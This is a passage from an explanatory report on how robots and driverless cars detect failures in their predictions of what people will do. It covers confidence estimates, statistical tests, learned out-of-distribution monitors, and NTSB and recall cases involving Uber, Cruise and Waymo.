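Later work extended the method to more people. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) gives each person a separate β, so one person who wanders doesn't reduce the robot's confidence in its forecasts of everybody else. Papers differ on whether a larger β means more or less confidence in the model. In *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023), a large β means the program ignores its model.

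Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran the method on a graphics card, which cut the time for one person's forecast to about 8 milliseconds. They tested it on a real robot among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. They fixed this by assuming that anyone standing still would not suddenly walk fast. That got the robot moving, but the same assumption would be dangerous for a car passing someone at a kerb.

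The robot still had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behavior. One version kept following its previous path whenever it couldn't find a collision-free one, so it did not always change course when it noticed danger.

### Updating the safe region at road speed

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applies the idea to a neural network that predicts how other drivers will steer and accelerate. The network's output is a bell curve, and the car divides its variance by β, which ranges from 1 at full confidence, leaving the curve unchanged, down to 0.03, which makes the curve nearly six times as wide. The car then finds the region the other vehicle could reach within three seconds and keeps out of it.

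Recomputing that region every time β changes would take too long, so Nakamura and Bansal trained a second network in advance on regions for different speeds and ranges of steering and acceleration. While driving, the car takes about 4 milliseconds to look up the region for its current level of confidence.

They simulated two encounters based on recorded traffic, with the car approaching a junction at 21 metres per second. The table shows how far the car was from its stop line when it detected a possible collision.

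| What the other driver did | With confidence estimates | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Made a U-turn from the far right lane | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Drove past a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

With confidence estimates, the car stopped before the junction both times by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. Without them, it crashed both times despite braking at 10 metres per second squared. Even at that rate, stopping from this speed takes 22 metres, so in the U-turn case the warning came about half a second too late.

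The two encounters show that the method can work, but not how often it would make a car brake unnecessarily. Nakamura and Bansal chose situations that the predictor was likely to get wrong, and they tuned the lowest β by hand on those same two encounters. The region also isn't a true worst case, because it includes only steering and acceleration near the middle of the widened bell curve.

### Testing a type outright

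A robot can also test whether each type could plausibly have produced the behavior it has seen. The hospital porter turns left on 60% of trips, but the robot's only types are A (90% left) and B (30% left). After 20 trips with 12 left turns, the robot assigns B a probability of 92%. But 12 or more left turns would happen only about 0.5% of the time under B, and 12 or fewer would happen about 0.04% of the time under A. A test that rejects a type when this probability is below 1% would reject both.

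Counting turns works here because each type always makes the same prediction. Albrecht and colleagues built a test for types whose predictions change from step to step. The program uses the type to generate about 50 imaginary sequences of actions, then scores how well each sequence, including the real one, fits the type's predictions. For example, one score compares the probability of each chosen action with that of the most probable action at that step. If the real sequence's score would be very unusual for the type (a p-value below 0.01), the program rejects the type. The program can also test the overall forecast it gets by averaging the predictions of all its types.

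In simulations of 10,000 steps, the test was often nearly 100% accurate when the agents chose actions at random, with probabilities that didn't depend on what the robot did. When the agents adapted to the robot, the test was generally good at accepting correct types but had mixed success at rejecting wrong ones. If a type is wrong only about how the agent would respond to a move the robot never makes, the record won't reveal the error. Having the robot act at random improved the results, because it brought out more of the agent's behaviour.

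The test needs more data to detect smaller errors in a type. The porter's types fail within 20 trips, but a small error could take thousands of observations to detect, and a car may get only a dozen observations of a pedestrian before they cross. False alarms are also unavoidable. If a car with a perfect model tested each of 1,000 pedestrians once at the 1% level, it would wrongly reject the model for about ten of them.

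Albrecht and colleagues suggest that if the test rejects the robot's model of the other agent, the robot could try new types, which the test doesn't supply, or switch to a "maximin" plan, the one with the best worst-case result.

### A "none of these" type

The robot can also add a "none of these" type to its list. In the porter example, this type could give left and right turns a probability of one half each. Suppose the robot gives it a starting probability of 5% and divides the rest equally between A and B. If 60% of the turns are to the left, the probability of "none of these" rises to 31% after 10 trips, 75% after 20 and 99.8% after 50. The robot's forecast of a left turn then approaches 50%, which is still wrong but much closer to 60% than the 30% it would have reached without the extra type.

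A robot can use ordinary Bayesian updating to notice that its model is failing, so it needs no separate test. A robot that infers β already has a similar way to notice, because every goal gives the same forecast when β is zero.

The "none of these" type must also assign probabilities to actions, so a listed type that predicts poorly can still be rated more likely. Suppose there are ten possible actions and "none of these" gives each a probability of 10%. A listed type that gives 20% to whatever the person does will fit the observations better, even though its forecasts are poor. The extra type therefore detects only models that predict worse than random guessing.

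### Corrections the robot can't explain

When someone pushes a robot arm to correct it, the robot's model may not include what that person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends work from 2018 on how a robot can recognise this. In one task, an arm carries a cup at the wrong angle and a person twists it upright. If the robot's model includes only the cup's height above the table, the robot may interpret the twist as a request to change the height.

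The program works out the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about, and compares this with the real one:

β = k ÷ [2λ × (size of real push² − size of gentlest push²)]

Here k is the number of joints the person can push, and λ is the model's weight on effort. A person who wants the cup lower will push it roughly straight down, so the two pushes are similar and β is high. Someone twisting the cup may also move it down a little, but a much smaller push would have done that, so β is low.

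The program turns β into a probability that the correction has an explanation among the known features. It learned this relationship from trials in which the researchers had told people what to correct. The remaining probability goes to a version of "none of these", which treats the push as noise. The robot then updates the weight it gives to a feature roughly as follows:

new weight = old weight − step size × P(explained) × change in the feature

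The robot learns from the correction in the usual way if it is certain that the correction has an explanation, and learns nothing if it is certain that there is none.

Twelve people tried this on a real arm. When they corrected a feature the robot didn't know about, its behaviour was significantly closer to what they were asked to teach than with the usual method (p = 0.001). When the robot did know about the feature, the two methods performed the same. Participants also reported less unwanted learning, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better or did the task better overall, which makes sense because it never learned to keep the cup upright.

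The robot can react after a single push, but one example may mislead it. In a related test, people showed the arm how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, a feature its model didn't include. Some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. Its confidence fell once it had demonstrations from all 12 people, because the other people had ignored the laptop.

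Bobu and colleagues suggest two responses when a robot has low confidence in its model of a person. A robot working jointly with someone can stop and ask what they want, while a robot that is only corrected occasionally can ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it seems riskier, since the person may be pushing the robot's arm away from something the robot can't see.

### Detecting failure in learned predictors

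The neural predictors in most driving systems have no list of agent types to test, and they can fail without any sign of it. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes forecasts that still look plausible when their accuracy has collapsed, while the predictor's estimate of its uncertainty does not rise. Snow at a junction could cause this if the training data contained very little snow.

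A robot can raise an alarm when its forecast error gets large, although errors also rise in ordinary complicated traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that these errors switch between a low and a high level, and it adapts the alarm's threshold to the current level.

Guo and Su instead look for a change in the pattern of errors. Their program groups recent errors into blocks and measures how far each block departs from the normal pattern, including the normal switching between levels. It keeps a running total:

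new total = max(0, old total + departure − allowance)

Suppose the allowance is 0.3 and a typical block departs by 0.2. The total then stays near zero. If the driver enters unfamiliar traffic and the departure rises to 0.5, each block adds 0.2 to the total. The total passes an alarm threshold of 1.0 at the sixth block and a threshold of 0.5 at the third. The lower threshold detects the change three blocks sooner but causes more false alarms.

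The table shows results on recordings of real traffic. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to an unfamiliar case than to a familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Traffic | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 93% | 24% |
| Mixed urban | 89% | 31% |
| Unstructured urban | 84% | 39% |

These beat the other methods in the comparison, but their false-alarm rates are high, and highest in the kind of traffic where a car meets the most pedestrians. The method also measures errors late. A car can't fully score a three-second forecast until three seconds later, by which time it has travelled 42 metres at 50 km/h.

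*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) avoids waiting for new movement by testing the predictor on movement the car has already seen. The method splits the recorded path in half, forecasts the second half from the first, and calculates how much the error would change the network in a training step. A large change suggests an unfamiliar scene. The size of the error alone was almost useless for detecting such scenes, with an AUROC of 51%, where 50% is chance.

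On data that included new cities and weather, the method reached 71%, compared with 57% for the best earlier one. When the researchers removed all left turns from another predictor's training data, it recognised left turns as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 70%. That is a clear improvement, but when a left turn is compared with a familiar manoeuvre, it still rates the familiar one as more unfamiliar nearly three times in ten. In a driving simulator, the method also gave better warning of collisions one second ahead than similar methods.

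Some monitors examine the internal state of the network that plans a self-driving car's own path. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared them with monitors that used only the car's motion, its planned path and its navigation command, such as "turn left". For one definition of failure, adding the internal state made little difference (the AUROC was 0.917 with it and 0.924 without it). For errors in the car's heading, the command alone gave an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. A monitor can therefore score fairly well by recognising turns, without detecting anything wrong with the network.

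### When the alarm doesn't help

Low confidence in the model doesn't show why it is failing. A spill on the floor, a destination missing from the model, a phone call and a faulty camera can all make someone's movements look erratic. The right response depends on the cause. A delivery robot should keep off a spill, but it only needs to give more room to someone on the phone. Fisac and colleagues suggest using a fall in confidence as a cue to re-estimate parts of the model, but the robot still has to work out which parts.

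A robot may also notice too late that its model is failing. While a woman stands at a bus stop, her behaviour fits the "bus passenger" type, and a car's confidence in its model stays high. Her first surprising action may be to step into the road, and by then the car may be too close to stop, even if its confidence drops to zero at once. Hu's second network is meant to give an earlier warning by estimating beforehand whether the inference is likely to hold.

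A robot also needs a fallback for when it detects that its model is failing. Widening its forecasts helps only if it has somewhere else to go, and stopping suddenly can cause a crash with the vehicle behind. A self-driving car therefore needs to leave itself room to maneuver even when its model seems to be working well.

A deceiver can avoid triggering the alarm by behaving as the model predicts until the moment of attack. Discounting old observations helps, because a long period of predictable behaviour then earns little more trust than a short one. In the example of the woman walking to the door, confidence never rises much above 0.97, however long she walks straight. But an attacker who needs only one unexpected move may succeed before the robot can react. To get evidence earlier, the robot has to provoke the behaviour it wants to test, as Shen and How's checkpoint robot did.

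## What do crash investigations and recalls show about misread intent?

Six US cases between 2018 and 2026 show driverless cars wrongly predicting what other road users would do. In one, a car killed a pedestrian. In the others, cars hit another vehicle, passed school buses that had their stop signals on, or failed to stay stopped for a police officer. Some errors were about what a person wanted, and others were only about how a vehicle would move.

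Official crash investigations and recall reports both describe such cases. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected crashes and can examine the car's logs. Companies write the shorter recall reports themselves and file them with the safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In all five recalls discussed here, the remedy was a software update that the company had finished installing before it filed the report.

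### A pedestrian with no goal

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and that the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

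| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
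| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly discarded the best evidence of where the woman was going, which was her steady movement across the road.

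Even with the right label, the software might not have predicted that she would cross, because it gave no explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted a crossing from her speed, but only if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian. Uber's own test operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from a crosswalk.

By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and about 48 metres away when it first labelled her a bicycle. A correct forecast at either moment would have left room to stop.

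The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid a collision within those limits. It then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to step in, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

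The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The failure to predict the woman's path was therefore one of several, and an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, a much simpler system that might also have saved her. It only had to detect that she was on a collision course, without working out her goal. Uber's design switched it off during automated driving because its radar and brake commands could conflict with those of Uber's system. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

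Uber added crossing away from a crosswalk to the software's list of possible goals, made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation doesn't show how the software would handle other behaviour missing from the list.

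### A driver in the wrong lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise wrongly predicted the path of a driver who was breaking the rules of the road. The Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) describes a vehicle approaching at about 64 km/h in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 40 km/h. The software predicted that this vehicle would turn right, into the road the Cruise car was entering, so the Cruise car braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other driver left the lane, went straight on and hit the back right side of the Cruise car.

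The lane was good evidence that the driver would turn, but the speed was evidence against it, since few people take a right turn at anything like 64 km/h. Suppose 95% of the vehicles in that lane turn right. Suppose also that one in 50 of those is going this fast so close to the junction, compared with half of those that go straight on. The odds of a right turn would then fall from 19 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, or a probability of 43%. (These figures are invented, and Cruise does not give the probability its software assigned.)

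Cruise argued that the software had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to cause a serious collision. The police found the other driver most at fault. Both points are reasonable, but a car has to share the road with drivers who speed and misuse lanes. Stopping protected the Cruise car if the other driver turned right, but exposed its rear if that driver went straight.

Cruise temporarily stopped its fleet from making such turns and reduced the area where it operated. A month later, it updated the software in all 80 cars to improve its predictions. According to Cruise's analysis, the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision.

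### When the evidence goes out of sight

A self-driving car also needs a rule for how long to rely on what it detected before its view was blocked. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise car drove into the back of a San Francisco bus that had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, and the bus slowed down.

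A Cruise car braked too late and hit an articulated bus at about 16 km/h, damaging the car's front wing but injuring nobody. The car's software had predicted that the hidden front section of the bus would keep moving forward and that the rear would follow it. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the car reacted to this prediction even though it detected the rear section slowing. Cruise updated all 300 affected cars within two days.

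The Cruise vehicle gave more weight to an old estimate of the bus's hidden front section than to fresh evidence from the rear section, which was in view. The estimate should have become less certain the longer the front section stayed out of view, and the slowing rear section should have corrected it. This was hardly a misreading of the bus driver's intent, because Cruise itself called the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable.

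In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars for what looks like the opposite mistake. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car no longer obeyed the signal once it lost sight of the officer. The recall covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet, and Waymo finished updating them on 6 November.

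The two cases need different rules for how quickly to forget. A bus can brake at any moment, so a belief about its speed goes out of date within seconds. An officer's instruction to stop normally holds until the officer gives another, even if a lorry passes in between.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A car that obeys anyone who waves with confidence would be easy to trick.

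A child hidden behind a parked vehicle presents a different problem, because the self-driving car has no earlier observation of the child to use. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. NHTSA says this happened during normal drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries.

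As in the simulations of hidden pedestrians, the right speed depended on the car's initial estimate of the chance that someone was there, and these surroundings were a strong reason for a high estimate. Both federal agencies have opened investigations, so it is too early to count this as a case of misprediction.

### One pickup, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix ran into a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. The Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck kept driving, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

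Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody. Waymo attributes the problem to an incorrect prediction of the towed pickup's motion but does not say what path the software predicted. A towed vehicle has no intent of its own, and the direction it faces is weak evidence of where it will go. Waymo updated 444 cars between 20 December and 12 January.

The second collision is more informative than the first. Two cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas with human drivers we could infer little from one driver's mistake with that pickup about whether another would make it. A rare object can therefore cause a string of collisions until the company fixes the software, although the fix then reaches every car.

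### Getting out of the way of a school bus

The clearest official example of misread intent is a Waymo recall involving school buses. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars had features designed to do so, and others to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), these features worked together until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intended behaviour of others.

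After that change, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software inferred that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 8 km/h, then carried on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

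Schools counted more incidents than that. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The totals can differ because police don't issue a citation for every violation and some incidents may have had other causes.

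Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus that is showing its signals. This repair doesn't depend on predicting the bus correctly, because the lights and stop arm already indicate that the car must stay stopped. The car may still wrongly infer that the bus driver wants it to move, but that inference should no longer make it drive on.

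The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average and still have caused problems in a rule that relied on the old method. Waymo doesn't say whether it was more accurate.

The violations continued after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether it had worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator's filing covers 2,895 vehicles and dates most of the known incidents after 17 November 2025, but the total number of incidents is hidden. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

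At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car then asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers at the scene did no better, but there were no crashes.

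### Which kind of error was it?

The companies do not sort their mistakes into the types of model error that researchers use, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Case | What the software assumed | What was really happening | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | An "other" object stays still, and a bicycle follows its lane | A woman was walking across the road | Missing goal, and discarded evidence |
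| Cruise, 2022 | A driver in a right-turn lane will turn right | The driver was speeding and went straight on | Likelihood model that trusted drivers to follow the rules |
| Cruise, March 2023 | The hidden front of the bus was still moving forward | The bus was slowing down | Old belief outweighed new evidence |
| Waymo, December 2023 | A path that didn't suit a pickup towed at an angle | The pickup kept travelling at an angle | Wrong model of motion |
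| Waymo, 2025 | The car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle | The bus was stopped with its signals on | Wrong intent, which then overrode a rule |
| Waymo, 2026 | The officer's signal no longer applied (apparently) | The car should have stayed stopped | Belief dropped too soon |

None of the six cases involved an opponent trying to deceive the car, and none depended on a subtle question about someone's state of mind, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb was waiting for a bus. This may be because cars handle the subtle cases well, or because they slow down for anyone near the kerb. Subtle misreadings may also be harder to identify afterwards. When a car misjudges a hesitant pedestrian and hits them, investigators have a record of the pedestrian's path but not of what the pedestrian intended to do.

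### How much safer are the cars overall?

A list of failures doesn't show how often a car fails. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's September 2026 figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles (about 437 million kilometres). The 82% and 841 figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where comparable human drivers would have had about 1,026.

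An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety points the same way. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

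The two studies differ in what they count and how far the cars drove, so the gap between 82% and 68% doesn't mean that either is wrong. The driverless cars have a large advantage in both. The recalls don't contradict that advantage, because most of the failures behind them would barely affect an injury rate. A car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count of injury crashes, even if a child was about to step out.

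It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from reading intent. Loupia notes that Waymo's advantage over human drivers is greater for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, whose intentions a car most needs to infer. But a driverless car also monitors every direction at once and is never impaired by alcohol, distracted by a phone or asleep. These differences would help it avoid hitting pedestrians even if it predicted their movements no better than a person does.

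### Near misses and quiet successes

Cruise reported one collision of the kind that led to its 2022 recall in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. With only one event, the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as one in 26,000. More importantly, the collision rate doesn't measure how often the software predicted the other driver incorrectly. If only one wrong prediction in 100 leads to a crash, because somebody usually brakes or swerves in time, a single crash would suggest about 100 wrong predictions, 99 of which would not appear in the recall report or a fleet's crash rate.

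A long driving record can hide a serious gap in the same way. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. After all those trips, the company either still didn't know that its software had no goal to assign to a person crossing there, or knew and hadn't added one.

The records also miss some harm caused by people misreading the car. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. Some of those drivers may have been following too closely and others may not have expected the car to brake when it did, but the count doesn't show how many crashes had each cause. If a driver swerves to avoid a hesitant driverless car and hits a third vehicle, the crash may not appear in the driverless car's record.

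Correct inferences are no easier to count. When a car slows for a pedestrian who then crosses safely, it may have inferred her intent correctly, or it may slow for everybody at that spot. To find out what the inference contributed, a company could rerun recorded drives in a simulator where pedestrians react realistically, once with its intent predictions and once with a simple projection of each person's speed, and compare the collisions.
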